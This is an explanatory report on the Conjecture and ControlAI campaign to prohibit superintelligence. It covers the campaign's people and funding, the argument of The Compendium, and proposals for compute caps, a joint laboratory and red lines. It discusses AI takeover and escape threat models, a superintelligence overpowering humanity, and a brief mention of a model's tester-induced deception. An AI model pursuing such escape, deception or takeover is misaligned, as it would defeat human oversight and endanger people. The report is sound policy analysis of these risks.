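# The campaign by Conjecture and ControlAI leaders to prohibit superintelligence

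## Who the campaigners are and what they want banned

Since 2023 a small group of campaigners, at first in London and now also in Washington, has argued that governments should outlaw superintelligence, both in national law and by treaty. By superintelligence they mean artificial intelligence that surpasses humans across the board and could overpower them. The campaign grew out of Conjecture, an AI company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in 2022, and ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti, who had worked at Conjecture, founded in 2023. Their leaders hold that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system and that building one anywhere could kill every human being.

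Many people outside the group share the fear. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Leahy and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those companies continued to build more capable systems. Leahy and Miotti concluded from the same statement that superintelligence should be prohibited, and their campaign aims to persuade legislators of this.

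### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI more capable than that. Neither term has an agreed technical threshold. ControlAI describes superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", and thinks it could arrive before 2030. The campaign's draft laws also define it by power, based on whether a system could defeat the authorities of a state. By this definition, a program that proved harder theorems than any mathematician would not be superintelligent unless it could also get its way against people trying to stop it.

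Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some proposals for regulation set their limits in compute because it is much easier to measure than intelligence.

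Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions. Others release them as "open weights", so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission to train or deploy certain models, and may get it by showing that its safeguards are good enough. A red line forbids a capability or activity regardless of safeguards. The campaigners want a red line at superintelligence. Much of the opposition comes from people who would accept licensing or lighter regulation but think a ban goes too far.

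### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Leahy and Black first became known for releasing free language models. In July 2020 they and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers who met on the chat platform Discord and set out to build a free counterpart to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. The year before, as a student, Leahy had built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model like GPT-2, the full version of which OpenAI was withholding at the time.

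EleutherAI released The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, in December 2020 and the first GPT-Neo models in March 2021. GPT-J followed in June 2021 with six billion parameters and was then the largest open model of the GPT-3 type in the world. In February 2022 the collective released a model with 20 billion parameters, trained on hardware from the cloud company CoreWeave. It became a non-profit research institute in early 2023 under Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit, and it continues to publish datasets and research. Leahy has since changed his mind about releasing powerful models openly, and his critics often bring up the contrast.

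Only Leahy and Black link EleutherAI's founding group to Conjecture. Gao did not help found Conjecture, and neither Alfour nor Miotti helped found EleutherAI. Conjecture began with four employees in late 2021 and introduced itself publicly in April 2022 as a start-up for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The founders planned to train and study advanced models without pushing forward what the best models could do. They kept a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and told their investors they meant to keep both.

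The company's research plans changed within a year. In February 2023 it announced a new agenda, Cognitive Emulation, which aimed to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Engineers might then be able to say in advance what a system could and could not do, even if they had no way of giving it good aims. In 2022 Adam Shimi ran an incubator at Conjecture for new alignment researchers. It seems to have missed its goals, and Shimi moved on to other work. But the company grew to at least 22 employees. Some people in AI safety criticised its leaders' behaviour.

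Leahy was also becoming a public figure. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That September he spoke about extinction risk in the House of Lords, and in November he attended the first AI Safety Summit, an international meeting held by the British government. Before the summit, he warned that it might do nothing about systems more capable than humans. He also worked with the newly founded ControlAI to press governments for a pause on AGI development.

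In March 2026 Leahy announced in an essay, *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI as its US Director. He had previously advised the organisation. Miotti has since written that Leahy moved to America, lives in Washington and leads ControlAI's work there.

Black helped found the company that several of the campaigners came from, but there is no public sign that he joined the campaign, and he may have had no part in it. Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Shimi and Chris Scammell wrote *The Compendium*, the group's long statement of its argument from October 2024. Miotti cites speeches, articles and parliamentary testimony as examples of the campaign's public record from 2023 to 2026, and none are by Black. Black is also missing from the staff list on ControlAI's *About Us* page, but this is weaker evidence because the list also omits Leahy and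 is probably out of date.

### ControlAI, its people and its money

ControlAI ran three successive campaigns between October 2023 and mid-2024, one of them against deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people), according to *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an April 2026 appeal to donors by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour. They still think there should be a law on deepfakes. But since the end of 2024 the organisation has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence. It now considers it a failure if staff spend time promoting other worries about AI, such as job losses or autonomous weapons, because, the three argue, people with a vague dislike of AI will settle for half-measures. They cite the environmental movement, which in their view took on so many causes that it ended up opposing nuclear power.

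By then the two organisations had several people in common.

| Person | EleutherAI | Conjecture | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Co-founder | Co-founder, chief executive until 2026 | Adviser, then US Director from 2026 |
| Sid Black | Co-founder | Co-founder | No known role |
| Gabriel Alfour | Not a founder | Co-founder | Co-author of its 2026 funding plan |
| Andrea Miotti | Not a founder | Former employee | Founder and chief executive |
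| Adam Shimi | Not a founder | Ran its 2022 incubator | Policy researcher on an earlier staff list |

ControlAI's funding is only partly public. According to press reports, its funders include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. ControlAI also appears in Germany's register of organisations that lobby its parliament. Its entry with the Bundestag (2026), last updated on 11 November 2026, gives a Washington address and covers only February to December 2025. ControlAI declares donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 for those months and names one large donor, Secure Future Research, whose gift for general purposes falls in the same bracket. At most about €10,000, less than a tenth of the total, can therefore have come from anyone else, including Conjecture.

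That €120,000 cannot be ControlAI's whole budget, because it would not pay the group's nine to fifteen full-time employees for a year. The staff figure covers 2025 and early 2026 and comes from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a favourable assessment from members of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. Most of the money must arrive by another route, presumably through the British arm.

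In Britain, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits, but it is not a registered charity. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby more freely than a charity can but whose donors get no tax deduction. Miotti and colleagues want a budget of about $50 million a year. They invite individuals considering a gift of $100,000 or more to get in touch, and say the organisation is not set up to take smaller gifts. So it probably depends on a handful of wealthy backers, even though its mailing list has about 200,000 people.

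ControlAI has still become more active, and reports having briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. It has made the most progress in Britain, where more than 100 lawmakers have signed its campaign statement. Its *2025 Impact report* describes a plan to expand next in the United States and open a presence in every other G7 country. The campaign now runs almost entirely through ControlAI, a non-profit, which is hiring while Conjecture is closing.

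### What the ban would cover

The campaign's central demand is a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence. It wants the ban to bind everyone, and ControlAI mentions American companies, foreign adversaries such as China, and non-state groups. The campaign does not support a moratorium on building data centres, arguing that this would not reduce the risk of extinction, and it rejects deregulating AI for the same reason.

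The campaigners would keep specialised AI legal, such as programs that read medical scans or predict the shapes of proteins. The statement that British lawmakers sign, which lgonza gives in full, credits specialised systems, "such as those advancing science and medicine", with boosting growth, innovation and public services. The *ControlAI* profile on Built In, a recruitment site, also describes the organisation as a supporter of narrower AI. The British statement is milder than the campaign. It says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not use the word "prohibit", so a lawmaker can sign it without endorsing a ban.

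The campaign's position is more awkward for the general-purpose models that more than a billion people already use, which fall between a medical scanner and a superintelligence. Miotti expects powerful AI to exist and radically disrupt society even under a global ban. But Miotti and colleagues also concede that a ban would, at a minimum, significantly slow the improvement of general-purpose AI, and that countries would give up economic and military advantages by agreeing to it. The slowdown seems hard to avoid. If no one could control a superintelligent system, a law that applied only once the system existed would come too late, so the rules have to cover the work that leads up to it. ControlAI's draft bill for the UK does this through what it calls precursors, which are resources, AI skills and research aims that bring superintelligence closer. How much ordinary AI development the ban would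 affect depends on how broadly legislators define precursors.

The campaigners do not say that the ban must be permanent. Miotti leaves open whether people should one day build superintelligence safely, under better institutions, but he thinks any such attempt would first require an enforced global ban. He also says he does not want to encourage general hostility to technology. If the coalition that won a ban went on to prohibit other technologies, he would consider that a bad outcome, though better than extinction.

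### Timeline

- **October 2023:** Miotti founds ControlAI, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit.
- **October 2024:** The campaigners publish *The Compendium* and a policy plan, *A Narrow Path*.
- **November 2024:** ControlAI begins its systematic briefings of UK lawmakers on extinction risk.
- **December 2025:** Leahy and Alfour testify before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.
- **March 2026:** Leahy announces that Conjecture is closing and that he is joining ControlAI.
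- **By December 2026:** Miotti has announced the first bill to ban superintelligence and the first American one.

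## The argument of The Compendium

The campaigners set out their whole case in *The Compendium*, which they published online in October 2024. They wrote it for people with no technical background and promised to keep revising it. In the summary they posted alongside it, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues asked anyone who disagreed to say where the argument failed to convince them. Readers on online forums responded, and some of their objections were good.

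Leahy talked through *The Compendium* in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from that November. He said the arguments about AI risk were scattered across blog posts and interviews, often in needless jargon. He also wanted to "drive a wedge" between people who want AGI stopped and people in the AI safety movement who want to build it carefully. He said safety advocates warn policymakers in Washington that AI may kill everyone, but answer no when the policymakers ask whether they should ban it.

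Miotti had made an earlier attempt at the case in *Taking control* (2023). Its introduction leans on authority: the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the bad case is "lights out for all of us", and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to warn of the danger. It blames "scaling", the practice of training ever larger models on more data, and takes the phrase "godlike AI" from Ian Hogarth, who then chaired the British government's AI taskforce. A year later Leahy and colleagues kept the comparison with a god and supplied an argument for it. It comes to six premises and a conclusion:

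1. Developers grow modern AI systems by training them and do not write them line by line, so they do not understand how the systems work.
2. Intelligence consists of many smaller tasks, and machines are taking over these tasks one after another.
3. Once a machine can do everything a person can do at a computer, it can do AI research, and it will soon improve itself into a superintelligence.
4. A system so much more capable than humans would decide the future, and could wipe people out without any malice.
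5. Making such a system act on human wishes is a problem far beyond the present research effort, and nobody is likely to solve it in time.
6. The companies in the race will not stop of their own accord, and their safety policies help them to carry on.
7. Therefore humanity must stop the race from outside, by building global governance.

### Growing programs from data

Programmers write ordinary software instruction by instruction, whereas AI developers start with a huge amount of data and, as Leahy puts it, grow a program on top of it. Nobody can read any of the resulting weights as an instruction. In conversation with the Future of Life Institute, Leahy compared such programs to Oracle's database, which one engineer says has about 20 million lines of tangled code. Engineers who change a feature must run millions of tests, which takes days, and then fix the problems behind thousands of failures.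 Ordinary software in that condition more or less stops improving because nobody can manage its complexity. A neural network keeps getting more powerful as its developers add data and processors, although they understand it even less.

This premise rests on observation, and few people in the field would dispute it, but it proves less than Leahy suggests. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and learned from experience which doses were safe. Still, the developers' ignorance means they can guarantee little in advance. They can use formulas called scaling laws to predict how far a model's average error will fall when they spend more on training, but not which abilities the model will gain. Leahy wants a science that would let researchers calculate how much intelligence it takes to drive a car, much as computer scientists can prove that sorting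 *n* items by comparing them takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps. He expects developing this science to occupy mathematicians for generations.

### From tasks to superintelligence

Leahy and colleagues dismiss most debate about whether AGI is possible as pseudoscience. They argue that humanity has no formal theory of intelligence, so people can only go by what they observe, and they observe machines passing human benchmarks at an unprecedented pace. Leahy thinks intelligence has no secret ingredient. He describes running a company as guessing what people think, reasoning about products and the economy, making decisions and writing things down. In 2024 ChatGPT could already do many of these tasks, though it could not yet replace a senior engineer or manager. He expected the remaining tasks to follow as models gained longer memories and became more coherent. He thought words like "agency"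 were empty unless they referred to something measurable, and that whatever people could measure was improving.

The argument then moves from observation to extrapolation. Leahy asked his interviewer, Gus Docker, to imagine a technology that doubles every two years and has taken a century to reach 3 units. At its average pace so far, it would take more than 3,000 years to reach 100, but with doubling it takes about ten. Docker countered that at 18 he had decided against getting a driving licence because self-driving cars seemed so close. Leahy replied that Waymo's cars were by then driving themselves around San Francisco. Still, a smooth doubling curve leaves out the years that often pass between a good demonstration and a reliable product. There is also some tension between saying that nobody has a theory of intelligence and being confident that it can be broken down into tasks of the kind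 machines already do.

Leahy defines AGI as a system that can do everything a person could do at a computer, including AI research. Its owners could run millions of copies, which would never tire, would work many times faster than people and could instantly share whatever they learned. He told the Future of Life Institute that he expected superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than all of humanity, to follow AGI within about six months. *The Compendium* says in one passage that AI would take weeks or months to go from humanity's level to beyond every human scientific frontier.

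Nobody had observed anything like this when he spoke, so this claim is also an extrapolation. It assumes that AI research is limited by a shortage of researchers. If experiments also need chips and time, a million extra researchers will have to wait for them. One reader thought a sudden jump was possible but was very unsure. Leahy said automated research was neither necessary nor sufficient for his belief that AGI was near, so a slower transition would not refute him. But it would give people more time to respond, and much of his urgency came from how little time he thought they had. In November 2024 he put the deadline in the next couple of years. Taken literally, that period is over. ControlAI now says that superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

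### Displacement without malice

The Compendium supports its fourth premise mainly with an analogy. Humans have driven many other species to extinction since the last ice age, mostly while pursuing their own goals and without wishing the animals any harm. Leahy and his colleagues expect a superintelligence to be just as indifferent to people as it reshapes the world. To convey what resisting it would be like, Leahy asks listeners to imagine that the entire American government is conscious, far cleverer than anyone alive and out to get them personally.

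The Compendium also uses chess as an analogy. It says that an average player, rated 1200, has one chance in a million against a grandmaster rated 2500, and practically none against the best chess program, rated 3600. These odds are wrong. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who is *d* points weaker has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), which is about 1 in 1,800 against the grandmaster and 1 in a million against the program. The weaker player would almost certainly lose either way. A reader made the more serious objection that chess is perfectly predictable while the real world is chaotic, so even an extremely intelligent player could not foresee everything in it.

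Several readers thought this the weakest part of the text. One pointed out that the comparison with animals also supports the opposite conclusion, since humans have founded zoos and nature reserves and are trying to bring back the mammoth. Another doubted that the stronger party always rules, because a driver controls a far more powerful dump truck, and generals who could overthrow their governments mostly leave them alone. This reader thought people might well control a powerful AI too. Some argued that a billion copies of an AI would find it as hard to organise a coup as human plotters do. Others answered that copies with nearly the same values would find it far easier.

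One reader who had skimmed most of The Compendium called it a good overview but found no detailed argument for the risk of extinction, and suggested saying so in the summary. The authors replied that several people had told them the same, technical readers much more often than others, and that they were working on it.

The critics are right that the analogy shows only what a far more capable party can do to a weaker one. Whether a superintelligence would do it depends on its goals and on whether its makers can influence them.

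### The alignment problem

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that once a superintelligence exists, its decisions will determine what happens, and human wishes will matter only if they shape those decisions. Solving alignment means ensuring that they do. The Compendium adds that people would first have to settle what they wish for, though religions and countries disagree about immigration, morality and the role of the state. Leahy and colleagues think the work would take several breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel prize and billions or even trillions of dollars.

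Leahy does not think the companies' methods come close to controlling a superintelligence. Developers correct a model for unwanted answers until it stops giving them, and he trusts this about as much as he would trust it with a dog, which will beg one owner for breakfast after another has already fed it. He can accept that level of reliability in a chatbot, but he argues that making chatbots better behaved, however far it goes, will not lead to control over a superintelligence. He accepts that people could in principle solve the problem by trial and error, but they would have to stop after each new model until they understood it completely. He says the companies instead take the largest step they think they can get away with.

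The Compendium relies here on a little observation and a great deal of analogy. When one reader asked for evidence that corrective training only hides bad behaviour, another cited three studies from 2024 in which safeguards that worked in chatbots transferred poorly to agents built on the same models. Someone else pointed out that one of the models had still refused 85% of the time. The Compendium also questions whether people could check alignment research done by machines, and likens the task to preschool children reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. A reader thought it more likely that smart scientists would be reviewing the work of somewhat smarter ones who had to show all their working. Another suggested training AI to follow a constitution, with rules for settling conflicts and for amending it, so that nobody would have to reconcile all human values first.

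The conclusion depends most on the premise that developers could not get a superintelligence to do what people want. Developers might not understand their systems, machines might take over every human task and improve themselves within months, and the result might be able to overpower everyone. But if its makers could still get it to do what people want, these would be reasons for great care, and for some governments reasons to hurry.

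Many people say that America must build AGI before China does. Leahy replies that this is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other side does. If China races, he says, everyone dies, and if America races too, everyone dies slightly sooner. His reply depends on the chance of controlling the first superintelligence being close to zero. If the chance were one in two, a government might reasonably rather take the gamble itself than leave it to a rival. Leahy complains that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a widely read essay predicting AGI, assumed that people would muddle through on alignment. The complaint is fair, but The Compendium does not show that people will fail. It gives reasons to doubt the methods in use, and the probability remains a matter of judgement.

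### Who drives the race

The Compendium argues that so many clever people are working towards superintelligence, despite the danger, because of ideology as well as money. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that before the recent excitement, the race to build it would have made no sense to a hard-nosed Wall Street analyst. He sorts the people behind the race into five overlapping groups. One is the effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported much of the work on AI safety.

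| Group | Who belongs to it, according to Leahy | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Utopists | Anthropic, many people at OpenAI, effective altruists | To build AGI first and use it to bring about utopia |
| Big Tech | Microsoft, Google, Amazon | Power |
| Accelerationists | Libertarians who think technology is always good | New technology, with nothing in its way |
| Zealots | A few people, among them Google's co-founder Larry Page and the AI scientist Rich Sutton | The replacement of humanity by AI |
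| Opportunists | People who were in blockchain before | Money and power |

The utopists began the race in small companies, and Big Tech now supplies most of the resources. Leahy considers the large corporations more ruthless but also more predictable, and he thinks the utopists are the bigger problem because the promise of utopia can justify almost anything. If AGI were a long way off, he would be glad to see ordinary profit-seeking take over. But he is alarmed that governments are getting involved. He accuses Anthropic and its allies of frightening the US government into a race with China, under a strategy they call the "entente". He compares this to Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, which critics feared would provoke the nuclear war it was supposed to prevent.

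Anyone can check who has invested in which company, but the motives are Leahy's interpretation. That interpretation is hard to test because he gives no weight to company leaders who play down the risk. He thinks people who took it seriously enough would have left, and he would ignore an oil executive's opinion of climate change in the same way. This is a good reason not to feel reassured by the leaders, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

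The Compendium treats company safety policies as part of the race. Leahy compares AI companies to tobacco firms that called for more studies of lung cancer. He says the AI companies ask for further evaluations, voluntary commitments and technical standards of their own devising while they carry on with their work. Leahy and colleagues say that the companies have co-opted many safety and governance efforts and undermined attempts at regulation. The Compendium also objects that the policies reverse the burden of proof. In most dangerous industries, it says, the law requires safeguards before any harm occurs, but AI companies propose to act when a danger appears, under rules that they can amend as they see fit.

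One reader replied that Anthropic's policy does look ahead, because it defines levels of danger before any model reaches them and requires safeguards to be ready when one does. The same reader agreed that it was bad to have no plan for enforcement by governments, and this seems to be the stronger half of The Compendium's complaint. Its accusation that Anthropic broke its word is less convincing. The Compendium quoted a statement that the company generally did not publish certain work, so as not to speed up AI progress, and contrasted it with the release of its leading model, Claude. The reader quoted the rest of the passage, which was about publishing research. In it, Anthropic also explained that it had held Claude back in 2022 and started to deploy it once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

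### What the authors ask for

Leahy wants no private company to build AGI in the foreseeable future. He says humanity should decide democratically whether ever to build it, and that the decision is not his. If he ran an AI company, he would ask the president for help, since no company can end the race by stopping alone. He would also bring in the unions and form a political party.

Leahy's advice to everyone else is much more modest. He told the Future of Life Institute that people who drop everything to fight extinction tend to burn out, and that most of the useful work is boring. He suggests spending an hour or two a week on it. Readers could write down what they want from the future and what they are unsure about, then talk to friends and contact their representatives. He knows a man who sends his local politicians a short weekly email about AI and has had three meetings as a result. In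 Leahy's experience, usually nobody has explained the arguments to powerful people, and few have considered and rejected them. This evidence is anecdotal, but ControlAI had begun to build its whole method on the same belief that autumn.

Some readers found the advice too small for the problem. One found it awkward that the text calls AI the most important issue in the world, says that almost everyone else has the wrong approach, and then recommends posting on Twitter and talking to friends. This reader said that people willing to devote a career to the cause would want something more ambitious. A co-author replied that the team had cut a closing section on how such small actions might add up to preventing extinction, because they could not get it right in time. The co-author added that they had written mainly for newcomers and that a second version should include bigger projects.

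### Tone and corrections

The prologue is more combative than the rest of the text. It includes the saying that evil triumphs when good people do nothing. One reader warned that this falsely implied that AI developers meant to do harm, and might make people stop reading. The same reader wanted a phrase about machines of "hateful" competition to say "indifferent" instead, since indifference would be enough to cause extinction. The authors replied that they had chosen the adversarial tone deliberately and would wait to see whether it put people off. They also declined to open by acknowledging how strange their claims sound to most people, because they thought this would make them seem less certain than they were.

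The reader was right about "hateful", at least, because The Compendium itself argues that no hatred is required. Leahy is inconsistent in the same way. He told the Future of Life Institute that systems and incentives cause most bad things and evil individuals seldom do, but he also called the people racing for AGI the bad guys who are going to kill everyone.

The authors gave way more easily on matters of fact. They had compared the $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019 with a present-day cost of $20, but the first figure was for the full model and the second was for a version less than a tenth of the size. A reader put the current cost of training the full model at about $250, which makes the fall in cost roughly 170-fold rather than 2,000-fold. The authors admitted the mistake and said they would correct it.

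They also promised to check another figure, for electricity. The Compendium had said that data centres for training AI used as much power as up to 1,000 American households, but a reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 leading chips used as much as about 121,000 households. The error weakened their own case by making the industry look smaller than it was. They also agreed to review a passage about OpenAI's o1 model, which had presented doubts about the model's reported deceptiveness as an example of people shifting the goalposts. A reader objected that the doubts were valid because the testers had induced the deception.

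### How the argument has changed

Leahy and Alfour returned to the text in March 2025 in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025), a podcast episode about the safety and governance of superintelligence. The episode's description calls their warning "intelligence domination", the old analogy that a sufficiently advanced AI could subordinate humanity as humans dominate less intelligent species. Subordination is a weaker claim than extinction and easier to defend. They also distinguished three levels of safety. An aligned system wants what people want, a corrigible one lets people correct it or switch it off, and a bounded one stays within limits set by its makers. Conjecture had been working towards boundedness since 2023, and the distinction partly answers readers who asked why a superintelligence must share human values to be safe. Leahy and Alfour also discussed the shortcomings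 of current approaches to boundedness.

The account of the race has also changed. In October 2024, *The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, said that the companies would soon have the support of nations. Its front page, as it was online in March 2026, says that nation states "are getting roped in too". That page summarizes the rest of the case in a few lines. The decisive claim is that no one knows how to keep control of AI that outsmarts humanity.

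Leahy's subject matter has narrowed since he joined ControlAI, because the organization focuses exclusively on extinction. In the 2024 interview, he spoke at length about other harms, including AI-generated junk on social media, more sophisticated scams and the ruin of artists' livelihoods, and he was impatient with the suggestion that nothing had gone badly wrong yet.

In 2024 *The Compendium* called on humanity to oppose the race to AGI, while the campaign now asks legislators to prohibit superintelligence. Leahy expects superintelligence to follow AGI within about six months, so for him the difference is slight. A lawmaker who doubts that timeline could vote to ban superintelligence and still let companies build AGI.

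## From compute caps to A Narrow Path

The first treaty the campaigners drafted would have closed that gap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that states prohibit AGI as well as superintelligence, and forbid anyone to train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Miotti posted the draft in November 2023, a month after two companion papers. The bibliography of *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists Akash Wasil as co-author of the treaty and of *Taking control*, but both papers list only Miotti.

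### A cap on training runs

Miotti wrote *Taking control* for the British summit of November 2023 and asked governments there to limit the compute used to train any model. Only an international laboratory could train models above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, which he put at around the size of ChatGPT. A company training a model above a lower "danger threshold" would first have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Training below that threshold would continue as before. The paper gives no figure for the danger threshold, but Miotti set it at 10^21 FLOP in the draft treaty. A data centre that performs 10^17 operations a second reaches 10^21 in under three hours and 10^24 in about 116 days.

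His reasons for choosing 10^24 were loose. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1998 that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought human-level AI could arrive within two or three years. None of this shows that the danger begins at 10^24 and not at ten times more or less. It is an argument for caution, and Miotti's limit was certainly cautious, since GPT-4 was almost certainly above it already. His treaty would have forbidden possession and use above the threshold as well as development, with no exception for existing models, so the signatories would have had to withdraw GPT-4 from the public. (Twice in *Taking control* Miotti warns that AGI could slip through if the threshold is too low. He must have meant too high.)

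Miotti wanted developers of models between the two thresholds to prove safety in advance. As examples, he suggested that they might have to show how a model reaches its conclusions, that it cannot deceive people of its own accord, and that breaking its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. He admitted that experts did not know how to demonstrate safety in this way. A strict regulator would therefore have had to refuse almost everyone, and the effective limit would have been closer to 10^21 FLOP than to 10^24.

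The model for this was nuclear power. Miotti described an American rule that requires a reactor's builder to show there is less than a 0.1% chance that it will raise cancer risks nearby. The actual goal is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of fatal cancer from other causes. Nuclear regulators can work with such a figure because they know how many people die of cancer, whereas an AI regulator has no comparable record of extinctions.

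### The draft treaty

Miotti borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments would report where they had large concentrations of advanced chips, negotiate terms for independent inspectors, and inform the United Nations Security Council if they suspected anyone of building highly dangerous AI. They would also set up a hotline between national leaders and protect whistleblowers. They would meet once a year in Geneva to review the thresholds. Miotti expected that these would need to be lowered, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same compute.

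The article that sets the compute cap also prohibits AGI and superintelligence, however little compute a developer uses. Miotti defined both by skill, which causes problems. He defined AGI as AI with human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", which could have been stretched to cover GPT-4, given the exam results he quoted. He defined superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains. The campaign's later definition depends on whether a system could defeat the authorities of a state, so it is much harder to apply to a chatbot unintentionally.

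The treaty defines FLOP too narrowly, counting only operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers train large models mostly with less precise 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading most of the computation would not count towards the cap.

Miotti intended the moratorium to be temporary. The signatories would negotiate in good faith to create an international agency that would research how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build AGI and superintelligence safely. The draft has no similar clause for lifting the outright ban on these systems, but its preamble says that people should create them only once the world is confident of controlling them. Miotti therefore presumably meant both restrictions to end together.

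Under his timetable, one major country would adopt its own cap and build a "kill switch", a set of procedures for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model in an emergency. Officials would rehearse these procedures, for instance by getting OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Governments would receive the treaty six months after the summit, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year. By November 2024, no country had adopted a cap and there was no treaty.

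### The joint laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, described the laboratory that would work above the cap. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, cloud companies would refuse to run any training job above 10^24 FLOP. The three thought this would need little new infrastructure, since the companies already track the size of training runs for business purposes. In the longer term, member states would keep a directory of advanced chips and stop exporting them, along with chip designs and manufacturing equipment, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

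Researchers at MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them easier to understand and keep within limits. They would move on to a slightly more capable model only after proving the last one safe. If they could not prove it, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Their first products would be scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and every member country would receive the results. General-purpose systems would come later and might automate a large part of the economy.

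This was a plan to build AGI slowly, in one place. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that their aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". They did not discuss whether governments would agree to it, but they acknowledged other weaknesses. One laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing ones, so they considered a network of fewer than ten. Compute might also become a poor guide to a model's power. Some of the safety research would also be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a much smaller model, anyone who stole the method could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful.

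MAGIC would therefore need exceptional security. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, its scientists would face background checks and possible prison for disclosing secrets, and it might be based in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that people can keep secrets on this scale. The project built the first atomic bombs and had about 130,000 workers at its peak. It is a bad example, because Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the bomb's design while the project was still running.

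The Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is a better precedent for MAGIC. But refrigerator manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, whereas MAGIC would have to invent a substitute for today's AI. Its proposers conceded that the safer designs then available could not compete with ordinary models given more compute.

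### Phase 0: Safety

The campaigners published a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced it on a forum for alignment researchers, the last two under their usernames. They asked what response to the risk of extinction would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, with countries acting together rather than one imposing its will. They had found no other plan that tried to answer the whole question. Their plan has three phases, numbered from zero.

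Phase 0 consists of laws and institutions that countries could adopt immediately. Miotti and colleagues believe that if governments implemented them properly, nobody would be able to develop superintelligence for 20 years. They think many buyers could afford to create it, and their introduction puts the cost at only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The introduction gives no source for this estimate.

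A fixed limit on compute could not work for 20 years by itself. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall about a millionfold in that time. Phase 0 therefore adds red lines for models of any size, intended to block each technical route to superintelligence separately.

One of the rules forbids AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. It is the most far-reaching, because the campaigners expect superintelligence to come from automated AI research. When a reader called it too costly and too unpopular to enact, one of the plan's authors answered that it covered only "found systems". Developers find these systems by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand, so most ordinary programs would be exempt. The reader replied that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI are found systems too. The reader was right, and the definition leaves a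 great deal for the regulator to decide. For example, an engineer who asks a chatbot to repair a training script is, strictly speaking, using AI to improve AI.

Another red line concerns AI that breaks out of its environment, for example by getting into computers its operators never meant it to reach. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House office collecting advice for an AI Action Plan, prohibits systems from escaping. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for lawmakers in any country, requires that they be unable to escape. Inspectors can catch an escape by watching a system, but to show that it could never escape, they would have to know everything it might do. Both versions also let the regulator forbid access to outside networks if it thinks the access is too broad, even when the owner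 has authorised it. A regulator could use that power against AI agents that browse the web and operate other people's software.

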